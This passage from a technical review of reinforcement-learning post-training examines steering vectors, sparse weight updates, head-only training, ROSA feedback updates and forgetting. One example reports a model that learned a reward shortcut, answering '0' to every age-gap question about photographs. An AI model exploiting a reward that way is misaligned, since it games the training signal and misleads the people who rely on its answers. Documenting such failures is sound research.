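The change also varies a good deal from token to token. When the vector enters at the first layer, the change at an individual token has an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the mean change, so only about a third of its squared length lies in the mean direction. When the vector enters at the second-to-last layer, the similarity is 0.92.

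This variation probably explains why earlier vectors do better. The average change that an earlier vector produces at the last layer is a fixed vector, so training at the last layer could have found it if it were the best choice. Unless that training failed to find the best fixed vector, the advantage of earlier layers must come from the part of the change that varies with context, including effects that reach later positions through attention. A direct test would measure accuracy after adding, at the last layer, the average change that a middle-layer vector produces there.

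Sinii and colleagues point out that a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two vectors affect behaviour differently. They trained further vectors at two middle layers, each at right angles to the earlier ones, and accuracy fell with every new vector. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that such alternatives can come close to the accuracy of the original. Its first set of vectors reached 67.5% on a science benchmark, and the eighth, at right angles to the previous seven, still reached 62.0%. Each set had vectors at 16 layers, which gives training more ways to achieve the same result.

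### Replications and the trouble with late vectors

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) independently repeated the all-layer experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Label-Free Steering*. Their vectors, trained on 40,000 problems with known answers, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 46.8% to 75.6%, close to the 74.7% in the original study. "To" was again among the tokens that best matched the vector at the last layer, this time in a general model rather than one specialised in mathematics.

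Cai and colleagues tested five other models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model with ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained vectors in the original model to imitate the result. One vector at each of 16 layers recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks, which included science questions, programming and following instructions as well as mathematics. For Qwen3-4B, the vectors contained 40,960 numbers in total.

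Fixed vectors applied at one layer at a time worked well at low and middle layers but deteriorated near the output. Changing the weights of the same late layer, either in full or with LoRA, remained effective. So an update can work at the last layers, but a change that is the same in every context fails there.

To check this explanation, they let the strength of the late vector depend on the hidden state:

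h + b σ(a·h)

Here b is the direction of the change, and σ(a·h) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets its strength at each token. Making the strength depend on h raised accuracy at all four late layers tested, but adding the same number of parameters without this dependence did not. At late layers, the learned strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the model applied the change almost fully at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

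Multiplying the late vectors by the head gave recognisable words such as "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". Vectors from earlier layers gave mostly unrelated fragments, yet they worked better. A model benefits from "Wait" after a doubtful step, but a fixed vector also makes the word more likely after sound steps.

A rank-one head update has some of this flexibility because its strength also depends on the context, so a well-trained one should outperform a fixed final-state shift. ROSA's head adapter did not, but its starting direction was probably random, which would have left it little chance to learn in which contexts the change is useful. Cai and colleagues did not train the head, so this prediction remains untested.

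The two replications differ on whether the initial gradient predicts which layers will work. Vakada and colleagues trained single vectors at nine layers and found that those with larger initial gradients reached higher final accuracy (rank correlation 0.92). In the models of Cai and colleagues, early and late layers had gradients of similar size but very different final results. The two teams used different training signals, and an initial gradient predicts only the first steps of training. In Cai and colleagues' study, vectors at late layers improved quickly, then levelled off.

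### New ability, or better use of an old one?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or mainly makes it use those it already has. The steering experiments are relevant here because a fixed vector can hold little new knowledge. If one vector per layer performs as well as full training, what full training added in those runs was probably close to something the model could already do.

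Several results support a version of this view in which training adds little mathematical knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.9% of MATH-500 before training and 57.5% with the trained vectors. A few vectors are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. More likely, it already knew a good deal but did not write complete solutions with the answer in a box. Much of the last-layer gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from one word, which a user could have added to the prompt instead.

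The training signal doesn't need to contain the correct answers. Vakada and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write many solutions to each MATH-500 problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. With the resulting vectors, the model scored 76.7%, compared with 75.5% when the same procedure used the true answers. Without any training, taking the most common answer gave 73.4%. Training the vectors mostly made the model give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by majority vote.

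A reward of this kind can also teach a shortcut. One test included 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. The untrained model mostly replied that it could not tell. After training, the model answered 0 to all 49, and the digit 0 was the token that best matched the vector at the last layer.

The same experiments also provide evidence of useful learning. The vectors trained on the 500 problems raised accuracy on 4,500 other MATH problems from 46.3% to 70.9%, so the gain did not come from memorising answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained vectors reached 79.5%, compared with 65.5% for voting, so they did more than reproduce the majority answer. In one visual reasoning problem that required increasing 20,000 by 26%, the original model stopped mid-calculation, while the trained model finished and chose the correct option. Learning to write out every step and check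 for the end of the question is useful, even if the model gains no new knowledge.

A shallow change to the network that makes "To" the first word can also lead to several hundred tokens of different reasoning, all produced by the original weights. An update that takes little compute and reliably has this effect is efficient, provided that the model can already do the reasoning.

That condition distinguishes reinforcement learning from some other kinds of training. Cai and colleagues found that training vectors could reproduce the behaviour of a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, but worked much less well when the teacher had been trained in other ways. When the teacher's behaviour was further from the model's own, full training worked best, followed by LoRA and then fixed vectors. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports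 a similar result for image generation. Training only steering vectors with reinforcement learning improved an image model more than existing reinforcement-learning methods had. For supervised training on examples, however, adapters recovered more of the gain than vectors of the same size did.

Strictly speaking, an update only changes the probabilities of responses the model could already produce, because the softmax gives every token some probability. A more useful test is whether the untrained model would find a correct solution within a practical number of attempts. If it solves a problem once in 20 tries and the trained model solves it every time, training has made an existing ability reliable. If the untrained model fails in a million tries, calling the ability "already present" explains very little. The voting results suggest that many of the MATH-500 gains come from making existing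 abilities more reliable. None of the studies tested whether training helps on problems the original model almost never solves, and their largest model has 14 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training of larger models can add.

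## What happens when training may change every weight, or only the head?

When training can change every weight, it makes very small changes throughout the model. In the one run with a measurement for each part, the head changed less than half as much as the layers below it, relative to its size. When reinforcement learning can change only the head, the reward hardly rises, although the main experiment used a learning rate that may have been too low.

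### Where the changes land

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models from before and after each stage of training. In the main comparison, reinforcement learning or preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, though the appendix lists one more preference-trained model at 53%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

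The changes reached all layers and all types of matrix about equally, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly moved. They were nearly full-rank, with an average rank above 99% of the maximum. A change can be full-rank even if most weights stay the same. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with nonzero numbers all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only one nonzero entry in every 4,096, yet none of its rows is a combination of the others. By contrast, a rank-one adapter usually changes every entry of a matrix, but the rows of that change are all multiples of a single row.

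Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the original model, updating only the weights that a full run had changed. The resulting model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. About nine in ten weights ended up at the same value in both runs, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001. The runs could agree this closely just because neither moved the weights much, since at this learning rate a weight needs roughly 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001.

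The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training text than on the algorithm. When supervised fine-tuning used correct answers that the model itself had written, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. When preference training used responses unlike the model's own, only 7 or 8% did. Adding a KL penalty made almost no difference, as 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

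### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculated that a stored weight changes only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003. The weight therefore needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

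*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that in runs on five models, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The effect was weak with 32-bit numbers, stronger with bfloat16 and strongest with an 8-bit format. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps add up.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again, using a test suited to bfloat16. They found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast remained. Part of it may come from the smaller learning rates usual in reinforcement learning, since most of the apparent sparsity of the updates disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

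They argue that training favours certain weights, so rounding is only part of the explanation. Training five copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two copies changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. But rounding alone could produce some of this overlap, because small weights cross the threshold more easily and all five copies started with the same small weights.

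The number of weights counted as changed depends heavily on the rule for what counts as a change. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in versions of Qwen3-14B trained with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) ignored any change smaller than 1% of the standard deviation of a matrix's original weights. By that rule, reinforcement learning on all the weights of a 14.8-billion-parameter model changed none of them. Although the sparsity results are good evidence that the changes are small, they are weak evidence that most of the model plays no part in learning.

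### How far the head moves

In the same run, *What Broke & Why* measures how much the head itself had changed after 200 steps. The table gives the size of each part's change relative to the size of its original weights.

| Part of the model | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.114 |
| Feed-forward | 0.106 |
| Head | 0.046 |
| Input embeddings | 0.026 |
| Normalisation | 0.0005 |

This is one run, and an average over the whole head can hide larger changes in the rows that matter, because most rows belong to tokens that seldom or never appear in the training responses. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* found that the largest change in the head was slightly bigger after reinforcement learning than after one kind of supervised fine-tuning, and took this as a sign that reinforcement learning mainly reshapes the output layer. This is weak evidence, because the maximum is a single entry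 among hundreds of millions.

Within the body, *PRISM* (2026) found the most widespread changes in the attention value and output matrices. Between 5.6% and 8.5% of the weights in these matrices changed by more than 1% in the two model families examined.

The head may also settle earlier than the rest of the model. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tracked how quickly each part of Pythia 2.8B covered the distance to its final weights, and the head was the fastest. Tomihari interprets this as the head learning first. But the measure scales every part's final distance to 1, so a part that barely moves can rank fastest.

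The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of its effect. Suppose the final hidden state has 4,096 entries, each +1 or −1, and training changes every entry of one token's row by 0.00001. If the signs of the changes match those of the hidden state, the token's logit rises by 0.041. If the signs are random, the logit typically moves by about 0.0006, or 1/64 as much, even though the weight change is the same size. A better test of the head's contribution would be to measure accuracy with the trained head on the original body, and with the original head on the trained body.

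### Leaving parts of the model out

Adapters allow a more direct test, because one can leave part of the model out of training and see what is lost. Hu and colleagues attached theirs to the attention matrices, and many later projects did the same. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone did about as well as adapters on both sets of matrices, while adapters on attention alone did clearly worse. Parameter count doesn't explain the gap, since attention adapters with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 0.24 billion. The result was the same in reinforcement learning on MATH problems.

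The published parameter counts suggest that the head had an adapter in all of these configurations. For Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256, the counts are 0.49 billion for feed-forward, 0.25 billion for attention and 0.70 billion for both together. The last is 0.04 billion less than the sum of the first two, so those two must both include the same extra adapter. An adapter on the head would have 256 × (4,096 + 128,256) parameters, or 0.034 billion, and including it reproduces all the published figures. An adapter on the input table would be the same size, so the extra adapter could have been there instead. If it was on the head, training the head along with attention did not make up for leaving out the feed-forward matrices.

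Thinking Machines found that even rank-one adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning. They had expected this because rewards carry little information. With 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and one bit per attempt, training supplies at most 320,000 bits, while rank-one adapters for the whole model have about 3 million parameters.

Other studies disagree about the rank. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) disputes that minimal ranks are enough for the best results. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found roughly stable performance at low ranks and an abrupt collapse at high ones. In *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026), reducing the rank from 32 to 20 in the layers with the weakest gradients lowered test accuracy but left the training reward unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with rank one being sufficient. The results may differ because Thinking Machines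 searched for the best learning rate in every condition, and the best rate for adapters was about ten times that for full training.

Training can also be limited to a single layer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found that training one layer with reinforcement learning could recover most of the gain from training all the weights, and sometimes exceed it. The best layers were in the middle of the model, as they were for steering vectors.

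This result undermines the conclusion Mukherjee and colleagues drew from the even spread of changes, that reproducing a fully trained model's behaviour requires updating all its layers. Backpropagation sends a gradient to every layer, so full training changes every layer whether or not the task requires it. The spread of changes is therefore a poor guide to which layers need updating. In reinforcement learning, the gradients are also spread quite evenly. In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, the 30% of layers with the strongest gradients accounted for only 35.7% of the total, compared with more than 80% in earlier work on supervised fine-tuning.

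### Applying the loss at a middle layer

Another way to train a particular part of the body is to calculate the loss there. All hidden states have the same width as the final one, so the head can turn the hidden state at any layer l into token probabilities:

p = softmax(W hₗ)

A loss on these probabilities sends gradients to the layers up to l, and to the head if it is trainable, but not to the layers above l. *Intermediate Direct Preference Optimization* (Kojima, 2024), an early test of such a loss on preferences, added the DPO loss at selected middle layers to the usual loss at the output. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a 32-layer model trained with the extra loss at layer 22 to those of an ordinary DPO model 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing such a small lead from chance would take about 1,600 comparisons.

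In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in reinforcement learning. They first applied the reward at one layer for a limited number of steps, then switched to ordinary training. For Qwen3-4B, they chose layer 6 of 36. That layer's hidden states became more like those at the top of the model, and the researchers report higher accuracy on mathematics than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

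The first stage has to be short, because the model became worse at predicting text when this stage went on too long. Applying the reward at layer 35, just below the top, made the responses repetitive and far too long. Although layer 35 is close to the output, its hidden states normally pass through the last layer before the head reads them.

### When a frozen body helps

Training the body can damage hidden states that were already useful. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) showed that full fine-tuning can do worse on unfamiliar data than training a new head on a frozen body. The problem arises when the new head starts with random weights.

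For example, suppose a pretrained body computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ and b₂ both equal to 1. A new head multiplies the feature by w, which starts at 0.5. The correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), but x₂ is zero in every training example.

If only the head may change, w rises to 2 and the output is correct for every input. If every weight may change, w and b₁ rise together until their product is 2. With small training steps, this happens at about w = 1.29 and b₁ = 1.55. The training examples contain no information about b₂, so it stays at 1. The model fits all the training data, but for the unfamiliar input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 its output is 1.29 instead of 2.

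Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head first and then the whole model. In the example, w would reach 2 in the first stage, so no error would remain to distort the body in the second. A language model's own head already suits its hidden states when preference training begins, so this distortion should be milder.

It applies more directly to reward models, which usually consist of a language model's body with a new head. This head has a single row w and gives a response the score w·h, where h is the final hidden state at the end of the response. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of training such a model on 8,000 preference examples. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

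| Training | Familiar data | One unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| New head only, body frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| Whole model | 66.1 | 65.1 |
| Whole model, with regularised hidden states | 69.0 | 71.9 |

Freezing the body lowered the score by 3.9 points on familiar data and raised it by 3.7 on the unfamiliar set, which fits Kumar and colleagues' account. The regularised version did best on both. It keeps the original language-model head alongside the reward head and adds a text-generation loss, so the hidden states must stay useful for producing text while they adapt to the preferences. With more training data, the frozen model lost its advantage on unfamiliar responses. Freezing the body therefore seems mainly to protect against having too few examples, and to do so less well than regularisation.

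These results don't apply directly to the language-model head, because it produces a distribution over the next token, while a reward head produces one score for a finished response. Feedback can still improve answers through a separate preference head, without changing W or the hidden states used for generation. The program samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score.

### Reinforcement learning on the language-model head alone

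Tomihari tested Kumar and colleagues' two-stage idea by using reinforcement learning to train Pythia 2.8B, with another model scoring its responses to general instructions. The first stage changed only the head, for one pass through the data, and the second allowed all the weights to change. Reward improved little in the first stage, but in the second it improved faster than when all the weights were trained from the start.

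The first stage is the closest thing here to a direct test of head-only reinforcement learning, but its weak result may understate what the head can do, because Tomihari used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁷, in both stages. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so training only a small share of the weights at the same rate usually changes the model less. In Thinking Machines' experiments, adapters needed a learning rate about ten times that of full training, and the head alone may also need a higher rate.

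It is not clear why the second stage went faster. Training the head first did not reduce the later changes in the hidden states, so Kumar and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit. Growth in the head's rows doesn't explain it either, because their average length barely changed, from 0.9892 to 0.9893. The rows that moved most in the first stage were those for the end-of-text marker, the line break and words such as "Supplementary" and "Ibid". In ordinary training, the rows that moved most included those for "bringing", "Several" and "Conduct". The first stage may have taught the model something about the layout or length of responses.

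Tomihari also measured how similar the final hidden states are for different prompts, which determines how far a head update spreads. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. For states of equal length, a head update made for one prompt would change the logits for an unrelated prompt by about 60% as much, so the prompts are much less separate than the contexts in the three-token example. With this much similarity, the first step of ROSA's head adapter would have the reverse of its intended effect in about 29% of other contexts if it starts in a random direction. Tomihari took these measurements at the ends of prompts, where the model is always about to begin an answer, so hidden states in the middle of different responses may be less alike.

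According to Tomihari, this similarity also helps explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident. A head update that makes a token more likely in one context also makes it more likely in most others. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, rewards would make those tokens even more likely. The explanation is incomplete because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so about as much of the signal makes sampled tokens less likely as makes them more likely.

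One experiment suggests that training only the head can preserve variety. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small four-layer transformers on artificial sequences and rewarded them for picking any token from the right class. Before reinforcement learning, the choice among tokens in a class depended on the context. Training all the weights without a KL penalty made the model pick the same token from each class almost regardless of context. The hidden states still contained nearly all the information the choice had depended on, but the model no longer used it.

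With the body frozen, this collapse did not occur within the 5,000 training steps. Head-only training may be less prone to collapse, or it may only be slower. Li and colleagues also analysed a linear head on fixed features mathematically and found that a shared preference for one token can grow there too. Protecting variety does not require freezing the body, since a KL penalty of ordinary strength prevented the collapse even when all the weights could change.

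### A theory of preferences in which only the head learns

Freezing the body also makes preference training much easier to analyse. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) studies DPO while following only the weights of the head. In a simple version of the setting, the model reads a statement and answers "yes" if it fits a desired behaviour and "no" otherwise.

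Let u be the change in the "yes" row minus the change in the "no" row. With h fixed, the DPO loss for one statement is

L = −log σ( β s (u·h) )

where s is +1 if "yes" is the preferred answer and −1 if "no" is. This is logistic regression, a standard way of separating two groups with a linear function. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average final hidden states for the two groups of statements. If the groups are equally large, the gradient at the start of training points along μ₊ − μ₋, and for small steps the average loss initially falls at a rate of

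β² ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / 8

per unit of learning rate. If the averages for one behaviour are twice as far apart as those for another, the model learns it four times as fast at first. Im and Li call this separation distinguishability, and conclude that training on several behaviours at once tends to prioritise those with more of it. A developer might care most about a subtle distinction, but the head will first learn whichever distinction the hidden states already make most clearly.

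The theory leaves out changes to the body. Full training can move the two averages further apart, so a behaviour that starts slowly may speed up later. Using one-token answers also avoids the problem of deciding which part of a long response deserved the reward. Because only the "yes" and "no" rows change, this version of the theory doesn't account for paraphrases, the same limitation that Razin and colleagues described.

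With the body frozen, the model also cannot learn some preferences, because the head can learn only distinctions that are linear in the final hidden state. For example, suppose "yes" is correct for hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "no" is correct for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average hidden state is zero for both answers, so the head's gradient is zero too.

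## Which updates stay stable when they are repeated?

ROSA's small updates did little damage over ten to twenty repetitions. Their size is a more likely reason than their location, but no experiment has compared how stable head updates and hidden-state shifts are when repeated. With repeated updates, a model may forget skills unrelated to the feedback, drift as small changes add up, or learn from verdicts that are wrong or unclear. In large training runs, rounding errors alone can make learning collapse.

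### Ten updates and twenty turns

To test for forgetting, Wei and colleagues applied ten successive ROSA updates to Qwen3-0.6B, using MATH problems it had failed to solve, and then tested the updated model on unrelated material. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 51.03% to 51.36%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text, went from 18.2037 to 18.2045. The paper does not specify whether the updates changed the head or shifted the hidden states, so the results do not favour either method.

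Wei and colleagues credit three safeguards: the program resets the model after each problem, changes only about 0.002% of the parameters, and applies a KL penalty. This test measured the model before any reset, so the reset did not affect the result. Changing few parameters is weak protection, since a large enough shift vector would make the model repeat one token forever.

The KL penalty limits each step but not the total distance, because ROSA measures it from the previous turn's policy. If every update were exact, the policy after k rejections would be

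πₖ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(−n(y)/β) / Z

where n(y) is the number of times the user has rejected response y. Ten rejections of the same response at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one rejection at β = 0.1.

The small steps are a better explanation. If the program multiplies token probabilities, ten updates at β = 1 against the same 500-token answer would lower its log-probability by only about 0.013 per token, and the effect on unrelated text should usually be smaller.

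The average KL divergence from the original model was 0.001. If that is per token, it adds up to 0.5 over a 500-token answer, enough to change which solution the model writes. The model can therefore behave differently on long problems even when its perplexity barely changes.

The earlier formulas suggest that a shift disturbs unrelated text somewhat more than a full head update does, because the shift acts at full strength in every context. The difference may be small, since Tomihari found that the final hidden states of different prompts are quite similar. Running the retention test once with each kind of update would measure the difference.

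To test for drift, Wei and colleagues extended the conversations on MATH to 20 turns. Qwen3-0.6B solved 64.8% of the problems with ROSA and 27.2% without it. Solved problems stay counted in these totals, so the totals would level off rather than fall if the model started to write nonsense. The share of remaining problems solved in each stretch of turns is more informative.

| Attempts | No update (%) | ROSA (%) |
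|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| 6–10 | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| 11–15 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 16–20 | 0.0 | 17.4 |

The updated model was still solving problems at the end, even though the remaining ones were presumably the hardest. This is good evidence that it did not collapse within 20 turns. The run probably used head updates, because its accuracy after ten turns, 50.2%, equals the head's score in the main comparison. No such run exists for the shift. The unexplained difference in first-attempt scores on this model also affects this comparison.

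### Keeping updates from one task to the next

Wei and colleagues also tried keeping the updates instead of discarding them. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 3% of the tasks within ten turns without updates and 14% with updates discarded after each task. Keeping the updates raised this to 16%, and learning from successes as well as failures raised it to 19%.

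If the test used all 148 tasks in the benchmark's published version, the gap between 14% and 16% is about three tasks, which could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that the kept updates did no obvious harm, since accumulating errors could have pulled the success rate back towards 3%. All the tasks involved programming, so the test doesn't show whether updates from programming harm other work. Here too, the paper doesn't specify where the updates were applied.

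Positive feedback needs some care. At β = 1, a success raises a response's log-probability by 1.72, while a failure lowers it by only 0.63, so one mistaken acceptance outweighs two correct rejections of the same answer.

Small updates can also store few separate lessons. A kept shift is a single vector, no matter how many tasks contributed to it. If one user wants shorter answers and the next wants longer ones, their contributions largely cancel. A rank-one adapter can push in opposite directions for the two users if their hidden states give a·h opposite signs, but it still applies only one pattern of token changes.

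### Why learning from the model's own answers causes less forgetting

Research on permanent training suggests that the source of the training answers affects forgetting more than the algorithm does. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicts forgetting in both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The study compared four training methods on science questions. Two sampled answers from the current model (on-policy training), and two used fixed data. The on-policy methods reached the same performance with a much smaller KL divergence. Whether a method also learned from bad answers was not the critical factor.

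A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the original model answers correctly with probability a. The closest policy that gives only correct answers keeps the original's relative preferences among them, and its KL divergence from the original is −log a, which is 1.6 if a is 0.2. If training instead teaches the model to give one specific wording of a solution, and the original model gave that wording with a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that the model already gives, so its divergence tends to stay nearer 1.6.

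ROSA's exact target also keeps the ratios among responses that nobody has rejected, which protects what the model already does.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower forgetting to on-policy data. GRPO is a common algorithm that compares each reward with the average for the same prompt. Replacing it with plain REINFORCE mainly affected how much the model gained on the new task. Fine-tuning caused severe forgetting when the answers were collected once from the initial model, but little or none when fresh answers were collected at intervals.

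The severe forgetting is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. If the collected answers were all correct, imitating them should move the model towards the closest policy. Repeated training on a fixed set may make the model memorise those particular answers, which could explain the forgetting. A developer who logs conversations and trains on them months later risks the same problem, because the answers will no longer come from the current model.

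These experiments do not compare the head with the body, but theory suggests that freezing the body wouldn't prevent forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a linear-softmax policy, which is mathematically equivalent to a head on fixed hidden states. In this model, supervised training on correct examples can still damage older predictions because it also fits the style of the examples.

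For example, suppose a model may answer "Yes" or "yes", and both spellings are correct. Reinforcement learning rewards them equally, so if their rows in the head start out equal, exact gradient steps keep them equal. Examples that always use "Yes" pull the rows apart, to a + u and a − u. The total weight of the two spellings is then

exp((a + u)·h) + exp((a − u)·h) = 2 exp(a·h) cosh(u·h)

The log-odds of an affirmative answer rise by log cosh(u·h), which is never negative, compared with equal rows. The increase is about 1.3 when u·h is 2 or −2. That is enough to make the model wrong on an old question where "no" was correct and led by 1, even though the training seemed to teach only capitalisation. Training can lower a to compensate on the new task, but the same correction may not work for the old one.

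### Unclear feedback and ROSA2

Real users often reject an answer without explaining what is wrong. In a follow-up study, Wei and colleagues found that weight updates alone levelled off, and combined them with rewritten feedback in a method called ROSA2. After each rejection, the model criticises its failed answer and rewrites the user's message as a clearer instruction, while the program updates a rank-one adapter. The next attempt uses both the new instruction and the updated adapter. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH.

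| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| Rewriting only | 63.4 | 6.0 |
| Weight update only (ROSA) | 62.2 | 6.3 |
| Both (ROSA2) | 80.8 | 4.4 |

The two methods gained 13.4 and 12.2 points separately and 30.8 together, more than the sum. But rewriting alone reached 71.4% in another comparison, which used a different rewriting prompt. Compared with that result, the weight update adds 9.4 points, and the combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains. The claim that the two methods strengthen each other therefore depends on which rewriting prompt makes the comparison fair. On the other four models, ROSA2 led ROSA on MATH by 4.6 to 16.4 points.

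These results provide little evidence about wrong feedback. On MATH, a program checks the answer and every failure gets the same standard message, so rewriting mainly supplies a diagnosis that the message lacked. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, was a better test of vague feedback. GPT-5.2 played the user and accepted an answer after an average of 2.1 turns with ROSA2, compared with 3.8 with ROSA and 3.5 with rewriting alone. Neither experiment included deliberately false verdicts. Reversing one verdict in ten would be a simple way to measure how quickly each kind of update goes wrong.

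Rewriting can also introduce errors. In one example, the user complains, "No, the tone is off and the answer still feels wrong." The rewritten instruction asks for a more concise, neutral tone and a fact check, but the user may have wanted a warmer tone. If so, the next answer follows a request the user never made, and the program then updates the weights based on the user's rejection of that answer.

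### Must a clearer prompt shrink the update?

Wei and colleagues state a theorem that a prompt which brings the model closer to the user's ideal policy always makes the required weight update smaller, but their proof doesn't establish this. They derive an upper limit on the size of the update, argue that such a prompt lowers this limit, and conclude that it must also make the update smaller. But a number that is at most 5 can be larger than another that is at most 10. They also treat the limit for the original prompt as roughly equal to the actual update, without justification.

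The three-token example contains a counterexample, in which the model moves closer to the ideal policy but ROSA computes a larger shift. Suppose the user wants B and rejects A. With the original prompt, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A clearer prompt moves probability from C to B, which gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the ideal policy, −log p(B), falls from 1.61 to 0.51, but at β = 1 the length of ROSA's shift grows from 0.66 to 1.07.

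A has probability 0.3 in both cases, so its target is the same. But with the clearer prompt, most of the remaining probability belongs to B, whose vector resembles A's, so separating the two takes a longer shift.

The claim may still hold on average. Wei and colleagues measured smaller weight updates with ROSA2 than with ROSA for Qwen3-8B on MATH, and the ROSA2 updates shrank from 0.035 at the first turn to 0.002 at the tenth. This is evidence that the updates did not grow out of control in that setting, but it does not make the theorem true.

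### Where the probability of a rejected answer goes

Even a correct rejection can have unwanted effects, because the probability it removes moves to other tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a user rejects the rarest. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the first token to 0.956 and cuts the second to 0.043, even though the user didn't reject the second. The ideal target would have kept the ratio between them at ten to one. After three such steps, the second token is below 0.01. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect in their work on the learning dynamics of fine-tuning. It is harmful if the first token is wrong and the second is right.

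The effect largely averages out when the model samples the rejected tokens itself, because it picks its most likely token 90% of the time, and each rejection of that token has the opposite effect. The danger is greater with old preference pairs, which may contain responses that the current model would almost never write.

Preference training can even lower the probability of the preferred response, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. In their example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. A small calculation shows how this depends on whether the update changes the head or the hidden state. Suppose the head vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 0.5) for "Never" and (0, −1) for "Yes", and the hidden state is (2, 0). The table compares a hidden-state shift and a head update that reduce "Never" by the same amount.

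| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| After the shift | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| After the head update | 0.797 | 0.155 | 0.048 |

The difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" happens to point towards "Yes", so shifting the hidden state raises "Yes" as well. The head update doesn't change the row for "Yes", and "No" gains nearly all the probability. A body update also acts through the hidden state, so it can have the same problem as the shift. The head update's advantage is clearest for single tokens in the context where the feedback occurred, because updates for longer responses overlap in more complicated ways.

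Wei and colleagues argue that rejecting an answer moves probability towards other plausible answers, because the model's earlier training guides the shift. This is true of their exact target, but the solver does not enforce it. Their results suggest that the shift is often useful, though they did not track which responses gained probability.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the AI company MiniMax's report on its reasoning model, describes a large training run in which accumulated negative feedback turned the later parts of long answers into garbled text. Wrong answers grew longer faster than correct ones and reached the length limit first, so the ends of long responses received disproportionately strong negative gradients. MiniMax controlled the problem without changing which weights it trained. It averaged the loss differently, limited the updates more tightly and stopped repetitive answers early.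 One rule ended a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 0.99.

### Rounding errors and the head

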